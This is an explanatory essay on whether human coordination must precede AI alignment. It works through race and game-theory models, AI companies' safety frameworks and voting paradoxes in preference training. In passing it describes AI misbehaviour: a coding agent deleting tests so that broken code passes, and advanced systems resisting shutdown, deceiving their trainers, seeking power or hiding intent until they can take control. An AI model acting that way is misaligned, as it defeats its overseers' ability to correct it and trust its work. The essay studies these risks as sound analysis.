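# Is human coordination a prerequisite for AI alignment?

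## What does it mean to say that human coordination must come first?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers mostly treat it as a technical problem of how to train and test the system. Some writers think the deeper obstacle is competition between the companies and states building AI. In their view, until these competitors can restrain one another, a technical method will come too late or make little difference. Others think researchers can solve alignment first, and that an aligned AI would then help people reach agreements they cannot reach now.

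It is hard to tell how much the two camps really disagree, because "alignment", "coordination" and "prerequisite" each have several meanings. Someone who says that coordination must come first may mean that a race would prevent anyone from discovering how to align AI, or that the discovery would be useless unless everyone adopted it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a program that fails its tests. An aligned agent would fix the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests and leave the program broken. This is a nuisance in a small program, but the worry grows as AI systems become more capable. Joe Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms every human expert at nearly every mental task. Such systems might resist shutdown,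 deceive the people who train them or seek power that nobody gave them. If this happened widely enough and nobody managed to correct it, AI systems would become the dominant actors on the planet and humans would be powerless or dead, an outcome Carlsmith calls a loss of control.

AI safety is broader than alignment. It means that AI causes no catastrophe, whether by accident, misuse, conflict or loss of control. An AI that helps a terrorist design a virus, as asked, is aligned with its user but not safe. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Stephen Casper (2025) illustrates the distinction with nuclear technology, which generates electricity or destroys cities as its users wish. Casper observes that engineers have more or less solved that "alignment" problem, but that the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons.

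Not everyone uses "alignment" in the narrow sense. Grietzer (2024) counts six problems that people in the field call "the alignment problem", including preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI good at the tasks people set it, teaching it human values, and making sure that AI leads to good long-run results for society. The choice among these can by itself determine whether alignment requires coordination. Alignment includes coordination almost by definition if it means good long-run results for society, but someone who means competence at set tasks can reasonably question whether treaties are relevant.

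A coordination problem arises when parties who each follow their own incentives produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. The usual example is fishing fleets that share a stock of cod. Each fleet earns more by catching more, whatever the others do, and together they deplete the stock. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, calls such a conflict between group and individual interest a "social dilemma". Human coordination, then, is the ability of people, companies and states to agree on restraint and keep to it.

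### Two developers, two games

Coordination problems come in at least two kinds, with different remedies. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, makes the difference clear. In a simple example, two developers of powerful AI must each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful, accepting the delay and expense of making its system safe, or to race. The numbers are what a developer gets in each case, and higher is better.

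| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 4 | 4 |
| Careful | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Careful | 5 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |

Two AI developers choosing between racing and being careful can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer whose rival is careful gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by being careful. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and nothing by being careful. Racing is the better choice either way, so both developers race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by being careful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player only has to know its own payoffs to reason this way.

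Trust does not help in this game, because a developer who is certain that the rival will be careful can get a payoff of 5 by racing. A promise does not help either if there is no penalty for breaking it. A prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement in the sense that something has to change the payoffs. Suppose a regulator fines any developer who races. A fine above 1 brings the payoff for racing against a careful rival below 4, so care becomes the best reply to care. A fine above 2 makes care the best choice whatever the rival does. The two developers can also enforce care themselves if they face each other repeatedly, since each can punish the other's racing by racing in the next round. But this threat has little force if the first win might end the contest for good.

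The stag hunt differs only in the payoff for racing against a careful rival, which is now 3, perhaps because whoever wins a reckless race must also live with the dangerous system that won it. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag after the other has gone off after hares gets nothing. In the simplest version, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, also counts as stag hunts games in which the hare hunter does slightly better when the other stays with the stag. The table shows a game of this kind, where the hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if both hunt hares.

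Here a developer does best to be careful if its rival is careful, and still does best to race if its rival races. Mutual care and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing course alone. Both developers prefer mutual care, but doubt about each other can keep them from it. Let p be the probability that the rival will be careful. Care is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so care is worth more only if p is above 2/3. Two developers who are each 60 per cent confident that the other will be careful will therefore both race, although both would have been careful had they been surer of each other.

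So in a stag hunt assurance is enough. Inspections, openness about plans or even talk might provide it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that players who cannot bind themselves can still reassure one another beforehand that the better outcome carries little risk. Threats are unnecessary, because a developer who expects the others to take care has no wish to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation requires 4p to be greater than 2 + 3p. This would take a probability above 2, which is impossible, so no amount of assurance is enough.

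The assurance a stag hunt requires depends on the payoffs. If mutual care were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would drop from 2/3 to 2/9. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses similar reasoning to argue that states' rivalry over superintelligence is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", which imperfect checks on compliance could resolve. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats either game as possible, depending largely on how bad each state believes a loss of control would be. In game theory, "coordination game" strictly means something like the stag hunt. People who write about AI use "coordination problem" for both games, so readers can easily miss that two writers who use the term may be asking for quite different remedies.

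### Four readings of the thesis

The claim that human coordination is a prerequisite can mean any of the following:

1. (Discovery) Without coordination, nobody will find a way to align advanced AI before somebody builds it.
2. (Aims) Without agreement among people about what they want, nobody can say whose aims the AI should serve.
3. (Adoption) Without coordination, some of the developers who matter will not use an alignment method even when one exists.
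4. (Aftermath) Without coordination, the world will not stay safe even if every AI obeys its operators.

The discovery reading is about time and effort. Katzke and Futerman argue that competing states have reason to shift resources from research on control to making their systems more capable, and the same reasoning applies to companies. This version of the thesis requires fairly little coordination. If only a handful of developers are close to building the dangerous systems, those few would have to slow down, but the rest of humanity would not need to agree on anything.

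The aims reading applies only under some definitions of alignment. A company that wants an AI to follow its own instructions does not have to consult the rest of humanity. The difficulty arises when people want an AI to serve human values in general, since humans disagree about those. A common reply is that researchers can work out how to give an AI an aim and leave the choice of aim to politics. Grietzer doubts that the two jobs can be separated so cleanly, because an aim that is easy to specify under one training method may be nearly impossible to specify under another. If that is right, the choice of method already favours some aims over others.

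Developers may not adopt a safety method because making a system safe takes time and money and may reduce its performance, a burden people in the field call the alignment tax. Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved once somebody has built superintelligent agents, has avoided a loss of control up to then, and can safely use the agents' main abilities, but says explicitly that disaster could still follow. The careful developer might hold too small a share of the world's power compared with its reckless rivals, or its method might be too slow to keep up with a race still under way.

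The aftermath reading assumes that all this has gone well. Casper argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe arises from the combined effects of many systems and the people in charge of AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. *Alignment Is Not All You Need* argues that even a world that has agreed to deploy only AI that does what its operators intend would be in danger of oligarchy, because whoever controls the AI would control most of what the economy can produce. Nielsen (2025) likewise argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escapes control.

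Only the discovery and aims readings literally make coordination a prerequisite for *alignment*. The adoption and aftermath readings are about safety, so a person could accept both and still believe that a single laboratory will solve alignment on its own.

"Prerequisite" is also a strong word, because it means a necessary condition, one without which the result cannot happen. A sufficient condition guarantees the result, and a merely helpful one makes it more likely. One commenter on Casper's essay illustrates the difference with the sealed laboratories in which virologists can handle the most dangerous viruses. Inventing these laboratories was worthwhile but not sufficient for safety, because virologists can still do risky work in less secure ones. The commenter thinks that humanity will survive only if it never builds superintelligence, or if it both develops adequate safety practices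 and gets the relevant people to follow them. Both routes involve some kind of restraint. The practices are not sufficient, because people must also follow them, and not strictly necessary, because humanity could instead never build superintelligence. But the commenter doubts that anybody could hold back forever, and so regards alignment as necessary in practice.

A prerequisite is something necessary that must also come first. A house needs a roof as much as it needs foundations, but the builders can leave the roof until later. Rules for the use of aligned AI, like the roof, might be necessary but able to come later.

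Evidence that competition makes developers cut corners is evidence that coordination would help, but not that it is necessary. To show that it is necessary, one would also have to rule out other routes to alignment, such as a cheap method found during a race, or one so good for business that rivals adopt it without being asked.

### Who holds it and who denies it

James Stephen Brown, a documentary editor who also writes about game theory, states the thesis in nearly these words. Brown's *The Alignment Problem No One Is Talking About* opens a six-part series on "humanity’s own alignment problem, one we need to solve, first". While editing a film about the risks of AI, Brown came to think that the experts in it agreed on a key obstacle: people cannot agree on what humanity's interests are, so it is unclear what an AI should be aligned with. This is the aims reading, and it is based on Brown's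 impression of some interviews. Brown describes the series as branching out from AI to coordination problems across society, and cares most about the conflict between the individual and the collective.

*Human Alignment*, Jordan Arel's entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, defines human alignment as a state in which most or all of humanity systematically cooperates for everyone's benefit, or in which something at least stops people from pursuing outcomes that leave humanity worse off overall. The state must also be able to last indefinitely. Arel says it "may be necessary" to prevent an existential catastrophe if the vulnerable world hypothesis is correct. That hypothesis, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless the world becomes much better governed. Arel's claim is closest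 to the aftermath reading because it concerns catastrophe of any kind. Human alignment would also take far more coordination than a slowdown among a few companies. *Is AI Alignment Enough?* makes a stronger claim, that human alignment is both necessary and sufficient for avoiding disaster.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made a similar appeal to larger audiences. At a Tokyo event recorded in Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), he asked how people might restore trust among themselves before they develop superintelligent AI. He found it odd that AI developers told him they could not slow down because they could not trust their competitors, but also said they could trust the superintelligence they were building. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the argument to the superpowers, which it says must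 work together or risk a race that AI wins.

Carlsmith accepts that solving alignment is far from enough to keep the world safe, but thinks a large part of the reason to want safe superintelligence is that it could then help people with governance and coordination. Another commenter on Casper's essay goes further and expects systems much smarter than humans to make most present worries about institutions obsolete, arguing that people can solve most coordination problems "by being smarter". Casper disagrees and expects the struggle over institutions never to end. Yet Casper does not think coordination must literally come first, and considers it more likely than not that existing alignment methods are already good enough for safety.

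## Does competition between developers leave alignment unsolved?

According to the discovery reading, a race leaves too little time and effort for alignment research, so the winner may build a system that nobody yet knows how to align. Researchers have modeled this risk mathematically since at least 2013. The models are crude, but they show which assumptions lead to disaster and whether anything short of an agreement would prevent it.

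### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill at building AI, c, is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

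Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who builds the AI, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can still win by lowering its own below s − D. Its payoff is the probability that its AI will work, which is then just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). So it will try to overtake whenever s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which means whenever s is greater than D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more, without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

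With a fixed lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster depends on enmity, which is how much the teams dislike losing. At an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. At 0.3 or below, the leader can be completely safe.

Some races in this model carry no risk even though the developers have made no agreement. This counts against calling coordination a prerequisite for alignment.

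The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed, but a real developer with no rivals could take as long as it liked and still fail. Taken literally, the model describes developers who know how to make AI safe but may not slow down enough to do it, which is closer to the adoption reading. It applies to discovery only if "precautions" include the research needed to find a method, and if doing enough of that research guarantees success.

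### More rivals and more information

The size of the lead is random in the model, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk over all possible leads. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1, meaning that the largest possible difference in skill matters as much as dropping every precaution.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
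|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two throughout the table. With more teams, the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. The average lead is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more recent model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms also shifts its resources from safety towards speed.

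Extra teams make the race safer, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than skimping on safety. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. The risk falls because only a weak team skimps on safety under these conditions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because two teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong incentive to cut corners. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that this information can make a race either safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close drastically reduce safety.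 In their model, making everyone's capability public is safer than leaving each state to know only its own, except in races where a small advantage in performance very often decides the winner.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model of two firms to examine knowledge of what a rival is doing, rather than of how good it is. Each firm keeps improving its technology until it stops for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits rises as the more advanced firm goes further. While that risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

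If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. The firms need no treaty for this. But if they learn of a stop too late, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The result also depends on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that the other is not the kind that races on regardless. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With a moderate amount, they might stop at once or never. With a lot, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

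A disclosure rule could therefore make a race more dangerous by revealing that a rival is close behind, or less dangerous by revealing that a rival has paused. According to Fudenberg and Koh, though, a firm that can quickly detect that a rival has paused may prefer to wait for the rival to pause first, and at moderate levels of trust this can prevent an early halt.

Economists disagree about whether a sufficiently terrifying danger would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the fear of coming second eliminates the value of waiting. The disagreement is about how rivals behave, so alarm about AI cannot settle it.

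### When safety research makes a race riskier

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that funding alignment research neglected in a race can backfire. They model two states racing to use a technology such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge rises by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. If it knows enough, it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides.

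In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states use it at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the trailing state can hold back because the risk is too high. Above about 20 per cent, the leader can also hold back, and if the other state catches up, both use only the weaker version.

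If researchers lower the risk of the powerful version from 21 to 16 per cent, each use of it is safer, but states that had been holding back now use it straight away. With the paper's other values, the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent.

This effect is generally called risk compensation, in which people take more chances with a technology when it becomes safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* confines the effect to races in which the competitors are not yet using their riskiest technologies. Where enmity is high, they may already be using them, and then safety research simply reduces the danger. The result is therefore a weak argument against technical work in the fiercest races, the ones that most worry people who hold the discovery reading. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay publishing small improvements until they add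 up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful version of a technology safe so that states choose it instead.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, describes something similar in a talk on *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody wants to deploy a badly misaligned AI system, because it is useless. A partly aligned system does many useful things but isn't trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it is huge. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". A company could reach it without any rivals, but a rival gives the company less reason to wait until its system is trustworthy.

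Stafford and colleagues also disagree with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a close race is the most dangerous. In their model, a state that is behind but still capable can be more dangerous if it badly wants to win, because its only chance is to use a technology it does not yet understand. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from human players, who were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind and also took account of what their opponent had done in the previous round. A simplified game is very different from a company's boardroom, but the experiment does at least show that the behaviour does not depend on everyone calculating their best strategy.

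### Turning a race into a question of trust

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, do not race to the bottom on safety even though their companies also gain by getting to market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make a drug company pay for much of the harm its products cause. In 2019, AI companies had much weaker incentives of this kind.

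They then list five conditions that would each make a company more willing to be careful: the company is confident that others will be careful too, everyone gains a lot when all are careful, everyone loses a lot when nobody is, a company that is careful alone loses little, and a company that races alone gains little.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets a payoff of 5 by racing against a careful rival and 4 by being careful too. Suppose customers would leave a reckless developer for a careful one, cutting the payoff for racing against a careful rival from 5 to 3. The game is then a stag hunt, and a developer will be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. If the careful developer would also keep some business after being overtaken, and so get 1 instead of 0, it only needs to be more than half sure.

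None of these changes requires the companies to sign an agreement. Askell and colleagues point out that repeated dealings between them can have the same effect, though less so if AI progresses very rapidly.

A race to the bottom also requires a reward for finishing first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the reward in AI may be small. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research, and they know more about what customers and regulators want. There may also be no finish line, in which case AI companies would compete indefinitely to stay ahead. The people who build the systems also have motives besides profit, which mostly favour caution.

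### What companies do about their rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, documents that set out what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the frameworks allowed for comparisons with competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's allowed it to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's also allowed it to lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of certain measures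 might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but removed the line in September 2025.

The companies reason that if a dangerous model is already available, guarding a similar one may not make the world much safer. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could tell when this is true, since it would need to know a rival's capabilities and safeguards, and companies struggle to measure even their own. Some harms grow with the number of people using a risky model, so a second risky model adds to them. If each company allows itself to be slightly worse than the last, standards can decline without anyone deciding that they should. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

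Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the company had hoped its example would start a "race to the top", with developers competing to be safer, but now suggested that this had not happened. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

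According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's old policy started from a high standard, which the company could lower if competitors did not match it. The new policy starts from a lower standard, and Anthropic will adopt stronger measures if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. This change fits the stag hunt very well, because the company has in effect announced that it will be careful if it can be sure its rivals will be too.

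This is good evidence that rivals' conduct affects what a safety-minded company will promise, but much weaker evidence that competition has left alignment unsolved. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and promised to try to match a competitor's better ones where the cost was comparable. Many of the measures in these frameworks are meant to stop criminals from misusing or stealing a model, and relaxing them would not affect alignment research. Competition may not be the whole explanation, since Anthropic also mentioned Washington's hostility to regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

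Companies have also been accused of breaking promises that are still in their written policies. The Midas Project tracks whether companies comply with their own policies, and its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies setting commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model. One of its examples is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. The case bears more directly on alignment than most, but a company may hurry a release for many reasons, and the example does not establish that OpenAI would have waited if it had no competitors.

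### Could someone solve alignment during a race?

A developer with a large enough lead could stop and use the time to work on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader does this whenever its lead is at least as large as the enmity. But this only works if the lead lasts. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, despite extraordinary secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord therefore expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak too, which would keep rival teams close behind and leave the leader very little time for safety research. Current leads do not look large. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights are eroding the commercial advantage of the big American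 laboratories. A leader would also have to choose to use its lead for safety rather than to get further ahead.

A few developers can create a lead by agreeing among themselves, which is the best argument that coordination gains time. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.95 and 0.6, with an enmity of 0.5. Working alone, the first team leads by only 0.05, so its safety level is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. If the first two teams join forces, they lead the third by 0.4, their safety level rises to 0.8 and the risk drops to 20 per cent. Including the third team would remove the risk, but the agreement between the first two provides most of the benefit. How much time such an agreement gains depends on how far behind the best outsider is.

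Reducing the trade-off between safety and performance would also work. In the model, complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. If it lowered the score by only 0.3, a lead of 0.3 would be enough for complete safety even at the highest enmity, where the risk had been 70 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards kinds of AI in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. A technical discovery could therefore take the place of an agreement, so the size of the trade-off matters greatly to the thesis.

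Nobody knows how large the alignment tax will be. Askell and colleagues count the money and time spent on testing and research, lost performance, such as a speed limit on a self-driving car, and lost income from products that a company decides not to build. Some of these losses may well shrink. Training that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful, which people sometimes call a negative alignment tax. Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer who pays the tax will then have an aligned system. Much of the tax comes from finding out whether a system is safe. Keeping people involved in decisions adds a great deal to it, since an organisation may need weeks to discuss results that an AI could act on in milliseconds. Krueger gives the example of a company deciding whether to let its AI proceed with improving itself. A cheap training method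 would not remove that delay unless people were willing to rely on the result without checking it.

Customers may pay for safety. A company that buys a coding agent does not want it to delete the tests, so developers have a commercial reason to fix that kind of misalignment, even during a race. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and talented staff. But customers can only reward safety they can see. Askell and colleagues compare advanced AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge, and warn against waiting to learn from failures that might be irreversible. A system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to seize power would satisfy its customers before that. Customers also suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Market pressure therefore helps most with ordinary unreliability and least with the loss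 of control that the discovery reading is about.

Finally, delay helps only if researchers learn something from it. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states benefit from waiting because they have a chance of learning more in every period. If researchers had no idea how to make progress, or could only learn from systems more advanced than those they were allowed to build, a pause would not bring them closer to solving alignment. Opponents of a pause also worry about a hardware overhang, in which computing power keeps accumulating during the pause and makes progress dangerously sudden afterwards. Krueger takes this worry seriously, but expects a far bigger jump when developers take humans out of the process, and thinks it better to prepare for going without advanced AI for a long time.

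These objections are stronger against an indefinite pause than against a slower race. Researchers can use the extra months to test the models they already have. Delay should also become easier to argue for as the field matures, because it is easier to ask rivals to wait for the answer to a specific question than to wait for safety in general.

Coordination is therefore not strictly necessary for discovering how to align AI. A developer with a secure lead might do it, or somebody might find a method that takes so little time and money that a race does not matter. If Casper is right that existing methods are probably good enough, the race may not have prevented the discovery. Coordination does raise the odds, by an amount that depends mainly on how hard the problem is. One laboratory's lead could cover a few months of extra work, but if the work took ten years, no lead now in sight would be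 enough, and the developers near the front would have to agree to wait or be very lucky.

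## Can an AI be aligned with people who disagree?

A laboratory with all the time it needed would still have to decide what its AI should aim for. On the aims reading, it cannot decide until people settle their differences, because "what humans want" does not yet refer to anything definite. The online essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* lists what an AI might be aligned with: individual users, shareholders, a democratic majority, the developers, or some objective morality or ideal that humanity has so far failed to find. These conflict, and the essay describes a universally accepted target as implausible.

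### Whose goals?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how that affects other people. It is socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

One of their examples is Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes politics much more polarised. If Mark finds out and carries on regardless, the system is directly aligned, since it does what he wants, but it is not socially aligned. If Mark is dismayed, the same system with the same effects is not directly aligned either, because he gave it a goal that left out something he cared about.

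Polarisation here is an externality, a harm to people who never agreed to it. An AI can be socially aligned and still have externalities. Korinek and Balwit think a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having. But somebody has to decide how much harm to accept for a given benefit, and people disagree about that.

The simplest reply to the aims reading is that direct alignment requires no such decision. A commenter on the "category mistake" essay defends this technical meaning of alignment but calls it "arguably useless", because it would leave the world full of competing and hostile agents.

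An AI's operator may also be a group of people who disagree. A company's managers quarrel with its shareholders and with each other, but the company can still give an AI definite instructions because it has rules about who makes the final decision. A definite target therefore requires some recognised authority, but not agreement among the people under it.

### A vote that goes in a circle

Suppose a developer wants its AI to serve a whole society and holds a vote to find out what that society wants. Three groups of equal size vote on three policies, A, B and C.

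| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever policy the developer picks, there is another that two-thirds of the people prefer.

This is Condorcet's paradox. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the society votes on two policies at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome. For example, C wins if the first vote is between A and B, but A wins if the first vote is between B and C.

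The paradox is a problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI. People compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score each answer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, such scores can match the majority's preferences only when those preferences contain no cycle. In the example, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible.

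Nash learning from human feedback, a method that doesn't use scores, trains a model to give answers that people prefer to a rival model's. Faced with this cycle, the model would give each of the three answers a third of the time. People would then prefer no alternative more than half the time. This is fine for a chatbot answering many users, but less helpful if the AI has to carry out a single policy for everyone.

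When Liu and colleagues divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three options, about 6 per cent of the divisions produced a cycle. They also proved that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows, assuming each person's ranking is drawn independently, with fairly even odds for each ranking. Real opinions are more orderly. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that in 86 per cent of the elections it covers, one option beat every other. A cycle among the other options does no harm when one option beats them all. Still, an AI can answer a question in thousands of ways, so it might run into cycles more often than voters with a handful of candidates.

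Perhaps a cleverer voting rule would help. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that none can solve the problem completely. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for society. Arrow asked for three more things:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
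- No single person dictates the result.

No rule can meet all these demands. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved a stronger result in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. Any rule that meets every demand except consistency will, for some set of individual rankings, produce a cycle through all the options. Society's ranking then contains no information about which options are better overall.

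So Arrow's theorem extends the problem from majority voting to every rule of this kind. But each rule is only guaranteed to fail for some possible set of rankings, which may not be the rankings people actually have. The theorem also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. A society can also give up one of the demands. It might award two points for a first choice and one for a second. This never produces a cycle, but the ranking of A and B can then depend on where people place C. In the example, each policy gets three points, and the society could break the tie by drawing lots.

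The theorem also poses a problem for the thesis that coordination must come first. The cycle would remain even if the three groups trusted each other completely and kept every promise. Coordination therefore could not guarantee alignment if alignment required a complete and consistent ranking of society's options. To be a claim about what must come first, the aims reading needs a more modest target than such a ranking. Otherwise, it implies that waiting for coordination is pointless.

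### Agreeing on less

Suppose there is a fourth policy, D, under which the AI would help anyone start an epidemic, and all three groups rank it last. They still disagree about A, B and C, but they can clearly instruct the AI never to choose D. Korinek and Balwit call an incomplete ranking like this a partial ordering, and count an AI as socially aligned if its choices never contradict it. They would accept near-universal agreement, so that a few dissenters could not veto a ban on discrimination. Declarations of human rights similarly settle a few questions and leave the rest open.

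Larger groups usually agree on less, so the list would be shortest for humanity as a whole. Korinek and Balwit think it would still include avoiding human extinction and keeping people involved in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons. But people who agree that extinction is bad may disagree about how much risk of it to accept in return for a cure for cancer. The partial ordering also won't settle every choice an AI faces, and Korinek and Balwit leave those conflicts to politics.

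Incomplete instructions may not be a problem. Grietzer points out that people can be caring and helpful to their friends without fully knowing those friends' values or life plans.

People who disagree about values can still agree on a procedure, as they do when they obey a law they voted against. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a procedure for countries that build their own AI models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would help write and revise a constitution, a document of principles that developers train the model to follow. Each provision would be marked as settled, contested or deliberately left open. To count as contested, a disagreement must persist after informed discussion, involve a minority view held by a recognisable group, and concern values rather than facts. The constitution would include the minority's version alongside the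 majority's, with equal standing. On contested provisions, the AI might describe both views, follow the majority's by default or refer the matter to a human.

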